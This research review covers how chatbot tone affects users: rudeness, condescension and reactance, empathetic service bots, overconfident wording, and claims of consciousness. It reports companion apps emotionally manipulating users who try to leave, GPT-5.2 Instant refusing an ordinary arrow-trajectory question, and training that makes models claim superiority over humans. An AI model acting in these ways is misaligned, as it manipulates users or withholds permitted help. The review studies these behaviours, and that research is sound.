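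Rudeness made people angrier and more irritable whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a human. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who knew they had a chatbot rated their anger at an average of 1.49 if it was polite and 2.64 if it was rude. For people who thought they had a human partner, the averages were 1.58 and 3.65. Rudeness therefore raised anger less when people knew the partner was a machine. Some people enjoyed the rude chatbot and called it funny or sassy.

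For negative emotions overall, Ludlage's averages imply an effect size of about 1.0 when people knew they were talking to a chatbot and about 1.9 when they thought it was a person. Both are large, similar to the effects of being excluded from an online ball game. The difference between the chatbot and person labels was statistically significant only for anger, not for negative emotions overall.

The thesis has three limitations besides its sample size. The polite chatbot made small talk about hobbies and routines, while the rude one also challenged what people told it, so some of the anger may have been about disagreement rather than rudeness. The groups also ended up uneven, with 35 people in the polite chatbot group and 20 in the group with a rude "human". That could be chance, or some of the most upset people may have left before the questionnaire. Ludlage measured only how people felt,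 so the thesis can't show whether rudeness affected their confidence or their work.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants tried to make language models produce stereotypes about a group they belonged to. Afterwards they felt more distress and negative emotion, but their self-esteem had not changed significantly on average. Some may still have lost self-esteem, since participants who reported putting in more effort tended to show a larger drop. The participants were also trying to get offensive output, so they expected it, unlike someone who opens a chatbot for help with homework.

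None of these experiments found a drop in self-esteem, but a single short session is unlikely to change how people see themselves in general. It might more easily lower their confidence in a particular skill, especially if, like Pepper's opponents, they have no other way to tell how well they are doing.

### When rudeness improves performance

Some researchers have found that people perform better with an unpleasant robot. In 2018 Nicolas Spatola, Ludovic Ferrand and colleagues in France used the Stroop task, in which people must name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Someone who sees "green" printed in blue has to ignore the word and say "blue", so the task measures how well people control their attention.

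The Loh Down on Science's *What does a robot and your boss have in common?* describes an experiment in which participants asked a robot some questions before taking a test. A friendly robot answered with compliments and a mean one with insults. Participants then did the test faster with the mean robot watching them.

According to IFLScience's *We are better workers when we are being supervised*, Spatola's explanation is that a "bad" robot seems unpredictable, so people watch it more closely. On this account, the insults made people more alert by acting as a warning. IFLScience notes that the study was small and that the benefit may not extend to other kinds of work.

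A robot may not need to be rude to have this effect. *The impact of humanoid robot's presence on human's cognitive control* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had to hold back a movement when they saw a signal. When they felt that a humanoid robot was monitoring them, its presence seemed to sharpen their attention, and they held back more successfully. A chatbot on a screen isn't physically present to watch its users, so it may not make them more alert in the same way.

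Harsh words may also make people try harder. In *Is this all you can do?* (Rea, Schneider and Kanda, 2021), 24 people did squats in front of a robot trainer that encouraged them either politely or impolitely. Participants exercised harder with the impolite robot and felt competitive toward it. They found the polite robot friendly, but sometimes unconvincing and insincere. Miura and Nittono's students complained similarly about compliments from a quiz program, which suggests that a machine can lose credibility by being too nice.

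Rudeness seems to help less when a task is more mentally demanding. In *Effects of gentle and rude vitality forms in social robots on humans*, Aoki, Rea and colleagues (2025) gave people several tasks to do at once, based on an aircraft pilot's work. Participants had to remember and enter radio frequencies, react to warning lights and keep a drifting target in the center of the screen.

In one experiment, a robot called iCub gave people advice such as "Please pay attention" during memory and tracking tasks. It used the same words for everyone but delivered them either gently or rudely. The gentle robot spoke and moved slowly and had a slight smile, while the rude one spoke harshly and moved quickly. People did better at the tasks with the gentle robot. Their facial expressions and skin conductance, which changes with sweating, also showed that they were more relaxed. Harsh delivery can therefore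 affect people even when the words contain no insult.

Rudeness may explain these mixed results by making people more alert and determined but less able to think. Squats take effort and the Stroop task takes attention, so rudeness could help with both. Remembering a radio frequency while steering is harder, and so is weighing the rewards and risks of eight gates. This is only a guess, because the experiments used different robots and kinds of rudeness. But most of what people ask chatbots to help with, such as writing, coding or making a decision, looks more like the harder tasks. Even if harshness made someone work harder, its effect on their mood might make them less willing to use the chatbot again.

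### The case for deliberately rude AI

If harshness sometimes helps, developers could offer it on purpose. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) argue that developers should at least explore the idea. They think AI companies have come to equate good behavior with servility, partly because of training in which people rate a model's replies by how they feel at that moment. Such ratings can favor the most comfortable reply over the one that would help the user most in the long run.

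By antagonistic AI they mean systems designed to oppose, criticize, interrupt or be rude to their users. The system might compete against the user in a game, argue against the user's ideas, or attack the user's behavior, appearance or character. Only attacks of the last kind are clearly insults, and the argument for them is the hardest to make. (Whether a chatbot that argues can change people's opinions is a separate question.)

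Cai and colleagues suggest that antagonism could help people become more resilient, release pent-up emotion, test their ideas or have fun. They held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented antagonistic systems. One team proposed an assistant that plays a hostile character so that young LGBTQ+ people can practice coming out. The researchers also tried their own game, in which the chatbot insults the player, who must find a creative way to agree.

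The researchers' evidence that harsh chatbots can help comes mostly from trying them on themselves. One told a rude chatbot about a personal problem, and its dismissive reply prompted the researcher to put down the phone and get on with other things. Ordinary GPT-4 had offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which led to a longer conversation but no relief. Another researcher still regularly uses a system that attacks every idea it receives. There were also bad results, such as Meta's Llama-2 telling one of the researchers that "quitting smoking is a stupid idea".

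They also asked GPT-4 to criticize a draft of their paper as harshly as it could. One of the main criticisms was that the paper lacked evidence that antagonism helps anyone. They felt defensive at first but then revised the paper, which is a small example of the benefit they have in mind. They accept that their workshop cannot show how antagonistic AI affects people, and call for controlled experiments.

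In the meantime, Cai and colleagues propose that developers pay attention to consent, context and framing. Consent means that users choose the antagonism after a thorough briefing, control how harsh it gets and can stop it at any time. It covers only what they agreed to, so a person who asks for brutal criticism of a business plan has not agreed to attacks on their identity. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the user being in control. If so, an insult the user didn't ask for would lack much of that benefit.

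Context means the user's state of mind and situation, which matter because the same remark might help someone one day and hurt them the next. Framing means giving the harshness a purpose the user understands, either by explaining it or by making it part of a role-play. For example, a teenager who knows the chatbot is playing a bigot can keep some distance from what it says.

People expect a trainer to push them, which might partly explain why harsh words seemed to help the people doing squats. Pepper's opponents had no such reason to expect harsh words, because the researchers did not reveal the study's purpose until the end. But the two experiments also differed in many other ways. A proper test would keep the insults the same and change only what people knew or had agreed to beforehand.

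Cai and colleagues concede that even a well-briefed person who can leave at any time may be harmed. Context may be the hardest condition to meet. Someone who turned on harsh feedback last month may be unable to handle it today, and a chatbot may not detect this from their typed messages alone.

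## Condescension and pressure: why users resist, stay to argue or leave

Users can resent a chatbot even when its wording is kind. "Take a breath" implies that the reader is panicking, and advice about dinner can imply that they aren't fit to choose a meal. Psychologists explain this resentment as reactance, the anger and resistance that arise when people feel that something threatens their freedom to choose or judge. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and researchers have since applied it to health campaigns, advertising and, recently, chatbots.

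### How reactance works

Reactance is a chain of events, and researchers measure each link separately:

1. A message implies that the user cannot judge or choose. Researchers ask participants how far they agree that it threatened their freedom, or that it tried to pressure or manipulate them.
2. The user gets angry and argues back, aloud or silently. Questionnaires cover the anger, with items such as "The message made me feel irritated". To capture the arguing, researchers can ask people to write down what went through their minds and then count the hostile thoughts.
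3. The user rejects the advice or does the opposite. Researchers ask people what they now intend to do or, better, record what they actually do.

When people move away from the advice, their weight of advice is negative. Someone who first guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and then settles on 180 has a weight of −0.2.

In *Interruptions During a Service Encounter*, Han, Yin and Zhang applied reactance theory to chatbots that fail while serving a customer. They described reactance as anger combined with negative thoughts and examined whether offering customers a choice would reduce it. Under the theory, a choice should help because it restores some of the freedom that customers feel they have lost.

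### Orders, polite suggestions and slips

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured most of this chain with a language model. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine situations where they were about to ignore good advice. In one, they had high blood pressure and had resolved to eat better, but now wanted fries and a Coke. In others, they were about to take a plane instead of a train, or water their plants with a hose. Each participant went through two situations and told the chatbot what they intended to do. GPT-4o then wrote one or two sentences to persuade them to follow the advice.

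Some participants always got orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe." Others got polite suggestions, which might begin with "I respect your choice". The rest got what Cox and colleagues call verbal leakage, in which the chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, as when it described someone "splurging on a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase".

The first four rows of the table show average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The last two show how often people said the reply would change their plan or had not affected it.

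| | Orders | Polite suggestions | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Not affected | 52% | 27% | 40% |

Orders felt more threatening than polite suggestions (effect size 0.77), made people angrier (0.70) and were less persuasive (0.81), all medium to large effects. Disapproving remarks that were immediately taken back felt about as threatening as orders, which suggests that a chatbot can't undo such a remark by retracting it.

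Some people who received orders wanted to do the opposite. One wanted to watch TV "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing that the advice was correct, so refusing advice doesn't prove that a user distrusts it. But one participant who resented being ordered to vote would probably have gone anyway, because the message was a useful reminder.

The reactance was mild, however. Even the average anger score for orders, 2.45, is well below the middle of the scale, so most people probably did not feel angry. They were also only imagining the situation. The polite replies often gave a reason, for instance that vegetables would be healthier, while the orders usually did not, so some of the difference may be due to the explanation rather than the politeness. The test of people's intentions also treated two answers from the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the result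 look more certain than it is.

Politeness also had a drawback, as many participants described the polite chatbot with words such as "bland", "generic" and "monotone", and one expected to forget its message. Some found the slips much livelier and compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend. Others found the slips rude, and one felt so shamed that they would probably have skipped the meal.

The evidence for boredom comes mainly from these comments and the low surprise ratings. When Cox and colleagues asked whether the message had grabbed people's attention and made them stop and think, the three styles scored about the same. The polite chatbot was the most persuasive, so boredom did no measurable harm over one message. Boredom might matter more in an app that sends daily reminders for a year.

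One way to keep a request direct without threatening people's freedom is to state it plainly and then add that they are free to refuse. Cox and colleagues cite research by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found this approach less threatening than either a direct or a polite request, and complied more often.

Several people called even the polite chatbot condescending or patronizing, and one objected that it sounded "like I hadn't thought of that before". In the imagined situations, they had already learned about the healthier or greener option and decided to take it, so a gentle reminder could imply that they were slow.

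### Sympathy from a customer service chatbot

A chatbot can provoke reactance without recommending anything. In three experiments published in MIS Quarterly, Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang studied how customers react when a service chatbot recognizes their frustration and expresses the same feeling. Some participants talked to a live chatbot based on a language model.

Sympathy from chatbots often made customers' reactions worse, according to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026). Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognize and respond to their emotions. They felt reactance, thought the chatbot was less competent, and gave lower ratings for service quality and satisfaction.

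*When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (University of South Florida, 2026) notes that sympathy from a human employee still helped. This counts against the simplest version of the theory that people treat computers as social actors, under which sympathy from a program should also have soothed customers. They may instead have felt that a program shouldn't comment on their mood, especially when they only wanted a refund.

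Neither of the university's articles gives sample sizes or effect sizes. They show that sympathy can backfire, but not whether companies lose many customers because of it.

What the sympathy is about may also matter. In an earlier set of laboratory experiments, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, distinguished between sympathy for a customer's bad experience with a purchase and sympathy for trouble that the chatbot itself had caused. They expected the first to make the chatbot seem warmer and the second to make it seem less competent, and they found what they called suggestive evidence for both. Perhaps sympathizing with someone about the chatbot's own mistake mostly reminds them of the mistake. (Whether an apology can repair the damage is a separate question.)

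In mental health services, sympathy seems to have the opposite effect. *Unveiling the human touch* (Kim and Wang, 2025) reports that emotional support from a chatbot reduced reactance there and encouraged people to disclose more about themselves. The results may conflict because people who open a mental health app, unlike someone with a missing parcel, have chosen to talk about their feelings, but the studies also differed in other ways.

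### The complaints about GPT-5.2

In early 2026, users complained that GPT-5.2 Instant, the most-used ChatGPT model at the time, talked to them as if they were distressed. It told people to "take a breath" or "stop spiraling" when they had only asked for information, and one user objected that telling people to calm down has never calmed anyone. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that users on Reddit felt "infantilized" and that some canceled their subscriptions.

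On March 3, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant and largely accepted the criticism. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), concedes that the older model could seem "overbearing" and make unwarranted assumptions about what users wanted or felt. In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins its answer with "First of all — you're not broken". The user hadn't mentioned being broken, so the reassurance introduced the idea it was supposed to dismiss.

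The new model's answer drops that opening and starts with how many people struggle to date in the city. OpenAI made the reassurance less personal and less prominent but did not remove it. The first sentence still adds that this is not usually because something is wrong with them, and the answer later includes the line "You might not be the problem".

In another example from the OpenAI announcement, a user asks for help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant first explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target. This reply is condescending about the user's motives rather than their emotions, because it treats an ordinary question as a possible threat. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked about the bow.

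These complaints fit the findings of Cox and colleagues and of the customer service experiments. The phrases were meant to be kind, but they made a claim about the user's state of mind, and users got angry and, in some cases, left. A major developer also considered the tone enough of a problem to change a product over it.

The Reddit posts don't show how common the reaction was, because people who felt irritated had more reason to post than people who felt comforted or didn't notice. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Entrepreneur's report gives the number of people who canceled, and some of them might have left anyway. GPT-5.3 Instant also refused fewer requests and made fewer factual errors, so a fall in cancellations after March would not have shown that the change in tone caused it.

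Complaints continued after the change. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, a user objected to a later model's tone after an update on May 28. The user found phrases such as "I understand why you think that way" patronizing and left almost every conversation annoyed. The user also complained about the model's competence, saying it lost track of the conversation and ignored half of each prompt, so it is hard to attribute their leaving to tone alone. This is a single post, so it doesn't show how widespread such complaints were after GPT-5.2.

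### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some chatbots pressure people who try to end a conversation. Companion apps offer an artificial friend, partner or confidant, and most make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their companies benefit when users stay longer. Users often say that they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records. The share rose with conversation length and could exceed 50%.

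The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a stock message such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers ran this test 200 times per app, for 1,200 goodbyes in all, and two of them classified each reply.

PolyBuzz replied with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app whose company is legally committed to public benefit, never did. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%. An earlier version of their paper reported 43%.

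The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot implied that it would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted that the user would miss something. In 13% of the manipulative replies, it wrote as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effects in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

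In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these lines in a short exchange with an imaginary app. They then rated their intention to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The table combines the results of both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
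| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative lines kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages people sent after the promise of "one more thing". It is that large partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. Even so, the promise's effect size for messages was very large, at 1.31, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 for the other four lines. The promise kept people in the conversation about 82 seconds longer.

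### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, then tested statistically which feelings could account for the extra activity. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger helped explain why they sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five lines, but not why they spent more time. This suggests that angry people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the effects.

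Participants rated their feelings only after they had finished chatting, so quarrelling with Jessie could have caused some of the anger that De Freitas and colleagues use to explain the quarrel. What people wrote supports their explanation, though. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative line, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. When Jessie tried to grab people by the arm, some replied "You can't stop me" or "Are you threatening me?"

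Many people stayed briefly out of politeness. Even after the chatbot's line about grabbing their arm, 43.5% of those who replied were polite, and one offered to talk again after 8 p.m. Heyselaar found no sign of such politeness toward a desktop tutor, but that program did not plead with users to stay.

A company that looked only at its usage logs would count curious questions, angry retorts and polite excuses all as engagement. Longer use after a hostile or needy message therefore does not show that the user is satisfied or trusts the chatbot.

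Another experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the same point without relying on an explanation of people's feelings. It compared the promise of "one more thing" with a neutral farewell after five or 15 minutes of conversation. The promise again made people stay longer and raised their curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, but it didn't increase how much they expected to enjoy the rest of the conversation. It worked about as well after five minutes as after 15.

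### Staying now and quitting later

Some of the lines that kept people talking also made them want to quit the app. Compared with a neutral farewell, lines in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm raised the intention to quit by 0.96 standard deviations, pleading lines by 0.80 and lines demanding an answer by 0.49. The first two also made people more likely to say that the company deserved to be sued. After the first experiment, participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot was "clingy" and "possessive", and one said it resembled an abusive former partner.

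However, neither the promise of "one more thing" nor "You're leaving already?" raised the intention to quit, although people rated both as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. According to the paper's abstract, the tactics that extend use also make people want to leave, but this is true of only three of the five tactics, and not of the one that produced the 14-fold increase. Companies may therefore lose customers if their chatbots are openly controlling or needy, but they have little commercial reason to give up a teasing promise that extends use more and annoys fewer people.

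The ratings came from people who had read a single exchange and had no attachment to the imaginary app. Someone who has confided in a Replika companion for a year has more to lose by quitting, and might put up with a plea that someone unfamiliar with the app would find repellent. They might also feel guilt, which did not appear in people who spent 15 minutes with Jessie.

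## Grandiose claims: credibility, reliance and belief in a machine mind

Insults and condescension are about the user, but a chatbot can also make inflated claims about itself. "I am very good at this" is a claim about skill, which users can often check. "I am superior to humans" ranks the chatbot above the user. "I am conscious" and "I have a special mission" are claims about what kind of thing the chatbot is, which users cannot check. These claims may well have different effects, since someone might welcome a skilled assistant but dislike one that claims to be superior. Researchers have tested claims of skill since the early 1990s and have more recently studied belief in machine consciousness, but they have rarely studied claims of superiority.

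### Computers that praised themselves

The first experiments on boasting came from the same Stanford research as the politeness experiment. In *Machines, Social Attributions, and Ethopoeia*, Nass and colleagues (1994) had 22 students use computers for tutoring and testing. For some students the computer praised its own performance, and for the others it criticized itself. The sessions were otherwise identical. Students with the self-praising computer found it more helpful and more responsive, and thought it had contributed more to their test scores.

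In a second study, with 44 students, the verdict on the tutoring came from either the computer that had done it or a different one. Students found praise from the other computer more valid and friendlier than self-praise. They also found it friendlier for a computer to criticize itself than to criticize another computer. As in the politeness experiment, they said that such social rules should not apply to computers.

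Boasting therefore did better than self-criticism but worse than outside praise. A boast can be weak evidence of quality and still be a better sign than self-criticism. Suppose that half of all tutoring programs are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones praise themselves, while the rest criticize themselves. A student who hears a boast should raise the chance that the program is good from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. After self-criticism, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. If an outside reviewer praises 80% of good programs and 20% of bad ones, its praise raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

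The first study compared only praise with criticism, so it cannot show whether the boast helped or the self-criticism hurt. For a chatbot, a comparison with a machine that says nothing about its own abilities would be more useful. Both studies were also small, and the similarly small politeness experiment failed to replicate decades later.

In the second study, students rated computers that criticized as smarter than computers that praised, which complicates the earlier evidence that critical machines don't seem cleverer. The results may differ because these computers criticized a computer's teaching rather than the student, much as Amabile's reviewers criticized somebody else's book.

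*Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reports the same preference for outside praise and adds that people treated different voices as distinct agents. A single machine might therefore get some of the credibility of an outside opinion by praising itself in a second voice. A chatbot product could get the same effect by having a "reviewer" character, run by the same model, approve its answers.

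Admitting a particular mistake may damage a chatbot's credibility less than general self-criticism does. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected its own error kept more credibility than one whose error was corrected by an expert or a web page. This fits the 1994 finding that criticism of a machine is friendlier when it comes from that machine.

### Confident wording and calibration

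Researchers have studied confident wording in language models far more than boasting. A statement like "I am sure the answer is C" is milder than a grandiose one because it concerns one answer rather than the chatbot's powers in general. But both give users a reason to rely on the chatbot, and the milder statement can be just as unjustified.

Users are well calibrated if their confidence matches the chatbot's accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers they feel 80% sure of are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group the answers by how confident people were, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

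calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

Suppose someone judges 100 chatbot answers. They feel 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 60% sure of the other 40, of which 22 (55%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, so their confidence is off by an average of 14 percentage points. Here, all of the error is overconfidence in the chatbot.

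Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this with 301 people in the United States. Each person read a language model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. For example, a model might assign its answer a probability of 46%, while someone who reads its fluent explanation is 95% sure the answer is correct.

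The models' internal confidence matched their accuracy much better than people's confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. People were also poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When the researchers compared a correct answer with a wrong one, people were more confident in the correct one only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with about 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence and 50% for guessing.

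In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models include the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in their answers. Each step up in certainty made readers more confident in the answer, whichever model had written it. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but did not help them tell which answers were right.

Confident wording did no harm when it was justified. The researchers reanalyzed the judgments they had already collected, keeping only those in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's confidence tracked accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. Across those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it,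 they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

### From confidence to reliance

People might not act on their stated estimates of an AI's accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this by showing bilingual people a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Each answered 30 questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese.

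People relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time. Separately, the researchers prompted models to express certainty or doubt while answering exam questions on many subjects. GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of its strongly worded answers across five languages. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two rates to estimate how often people would rely on a confident mistake:

- **English:** 66.3% reliance × 11.3% errors = 7.5%
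- **Japanese:** 78.9% reliance × 14.9% errors = 11.7%

English speakers would rely on a wrong answer in seven or eight of every 100 strongly worded replies. This estimate is rough because it combines a reliance rate from geography trivia with an error rate from exam questions. The error rate also comes from a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence of how often current models are wrong.

People relied even more on plain answers that began "The answer is" than on declarations of certainty. Perhaps insisting on certainty reminds listeners that there is something to doubt. A chatbot can therefore lead people to rely on it more than they should without boasting, simply by leaving out expressions of uncertainty.

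Too much confidence can also reduce trust. Aalborg University described a 24-person test in which confident wording raised trust in a chatbot's competence, but some participants became skeptical when it seemed too sure of itself. One said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately." Participants in *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) also had mixed feelings about AI search tools. One likened their style to a "God Voice". Another believed an answer without checking its source, then began to doubt it after finding that the source was bad.

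But most people may never notice that a system is overconfident. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people who used an overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. The group that used it followed its suggestions more often than a comparison group did, and had a higher rate of misuse (overreliance), at 41% compared with 28%. The groups' stated trust did not differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the overreliance.

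A generally authoritative manner seems to matter less than certainty about a particular answer, although the evidence is weak. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with a GPT-4o fundraiser for a fictional wildlife charity, then say how much of a virtual €10 they would give. The researchers told some versions to sound authoritative by making statements instead of asking questions, preferring "we" to "I" and avoiding words like "maybe". Other versions apologized and hesitated. The authoritative style made no significant difference to people's trust in the chatbot or how much they gave.

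Many people may not have noticed the chatbot's style. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified whether the chatbot was authoritative or submissive. When it was both submissive and optimistic, fewer than one in four recognized it as submissive. An analysis of the chatbot's vocabulary also found no significant difference in expressions of certainty. The experiment therefore can't rule out that more obvious self-assurance would have an effect, and it did not test boasting.

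People did notice whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic. They trusted the pessimistic versions less but tended to give them slightly more money, though the difference was only marginally significant. People don't necessarily follow an adviser they like, either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed how much people donated to charity.

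### Who thinks a chatbot is conscious

When a chatbot claims to be conscious, the people reading it usually doubt it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), people rated the likelihood that a computer could ever become conscious at an average of 2.28, on a scale where 3 meant "somewhat". But many people don't rule it out. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious). Forty-three percent chose 1, and the other 57% allowed at least some possibility. Half of all ratings were 6 or lower, so the result doesn't show that most people think ChatGPT is conscious.

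People are much more willing to believe that a chatbot can think than that it can feel. The 529 people surveyed in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) rated ChatGPT higher for thinking than infants, animals and robots, but lower than adults. For experience, such as having feelings, they rated it lower than everything except robots.

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which people read samples of conversation with a chatbot and judged how likely it was to be conscious. They judged chatbots more likely to be conscious when the chatbots reflected on their own thinking or expressed emotion, and less likely when they displayed knowledge. A chatbot that describes having an inner life might therefore persuade some readers that it is conscious.

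Other people's descriptions of chatbots have less consistent effects. Stone found no difference between describing language models in humanlike and computational terms in a news story. However, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing them as companions changed people's views. Neither result shows what happens when the chatbot makes the claim itself. Its words might be more vivid than a news story, but people may discount them, as Nass's students discounted self-praise.

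It is also hard to know what people mean when they call a chatbot conscious. Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that this claim could express in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* A survey respondent might give the answer that seems expected, a user of the companion app Replika might be playing along as if with a cartoon character, and a cautious person might treat a chatbot as conscious without believing that it is. Others sincerely believe it, and a few are delusional. Only some of these people would act on what they said.

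Peters notes that studies of the subject have relied on self-reports. People might deny that a chatbot is conscious but feel guilty after insulting it. A questionnaire could therefore overstate belief among people who are playing along and miss an unspoken reaction among people who deny believing.

### Whether a machine mind earns trust

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who saw ChatGPT as more conscious were also more willing to take its advice. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

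When the advice disagreed with them, participants switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% before the advice to 63.1% after it, because the advice was right about as often as they were.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not take its advice more often. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), with strong evidence against a positive one. Participants had also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states. Those who credited it with more intelligence, including memory and reasoning, took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for feelings, including happiness and fear, took it somewhat less often. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and therefore as a worse source of population figures.

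In questionnaires, however, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious reported trusting its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. This may partly explain why earlier research linked belief in a machine mind to greater trust. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), for example, cites evidence that people trust an AI more, and are keener to use it, when they think it has a more sophisticated mind. A "sophisticated mind" can also mean intelligence, feeling or both, and in Colombatto's experiment these were related to taking advice in opposite ways.

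Colombatto and colleagues did not change anyone's beliefs about ChatGPT, so their study can't show that seeing it as intelligent makes people follow its advice. General enthusiasm for technology might cause both. The task also had little to do with emotion. The researchers point out that believing ChatGPT can feel might matter more when someone wants advice about a relationship or their mental health.

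The nearest evidence on a chatbot's own claims comes from *CompanionSim* (2026), in which people rated simulated companion chatbots. People had less cognitive trust (trust in competence and reliability) in chatbots that claimed to have desires or a physical body. Claiming a relationship with the user also lowered cognitive trust, as well as emotional trust, likability and how human the chatbot seemed.

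But chatbots that said they were AI rather than human also lost cognitive trust and became less likable. Some readers may prefer a chatbot that doesn't talk about itself. Wanting something or having a body also isn't quite the same as being conscious, so these results don't settle how people respond to a direct claim of consciousness.

Together with Colombatto's results, these findings suggest that a chatbot is unlikely to gain authority on factual questions by claiming to be conscious. They may not apply well to long emotional conversations, such as the delusional ones in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), where chatbots claimed to have feelings or be sentient to all but one participant.

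### Claims of superiority and hostility

No published experiment appears to have measured how users react when a chatbot claims that it is superior to humans, that humans should serve AI, or that it has a special mission. Work on emergent misalignment shows that training can make models produce such statements, but it examined the models rather than the people who read their output.

Some studies have tested how people respond to machines that outperform them. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes an experiment with mock video interviews of two robots, one very humanlike and one not. A narrator said either that the robot had various mental and physical abilities or that its abilities exceeded those of humans. People felt threatened only by the humanlike robot, and only when it was described as exceeding humans. A text chatbot has no body but writes much like a person, so it's unclear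 which robot it resembles more.

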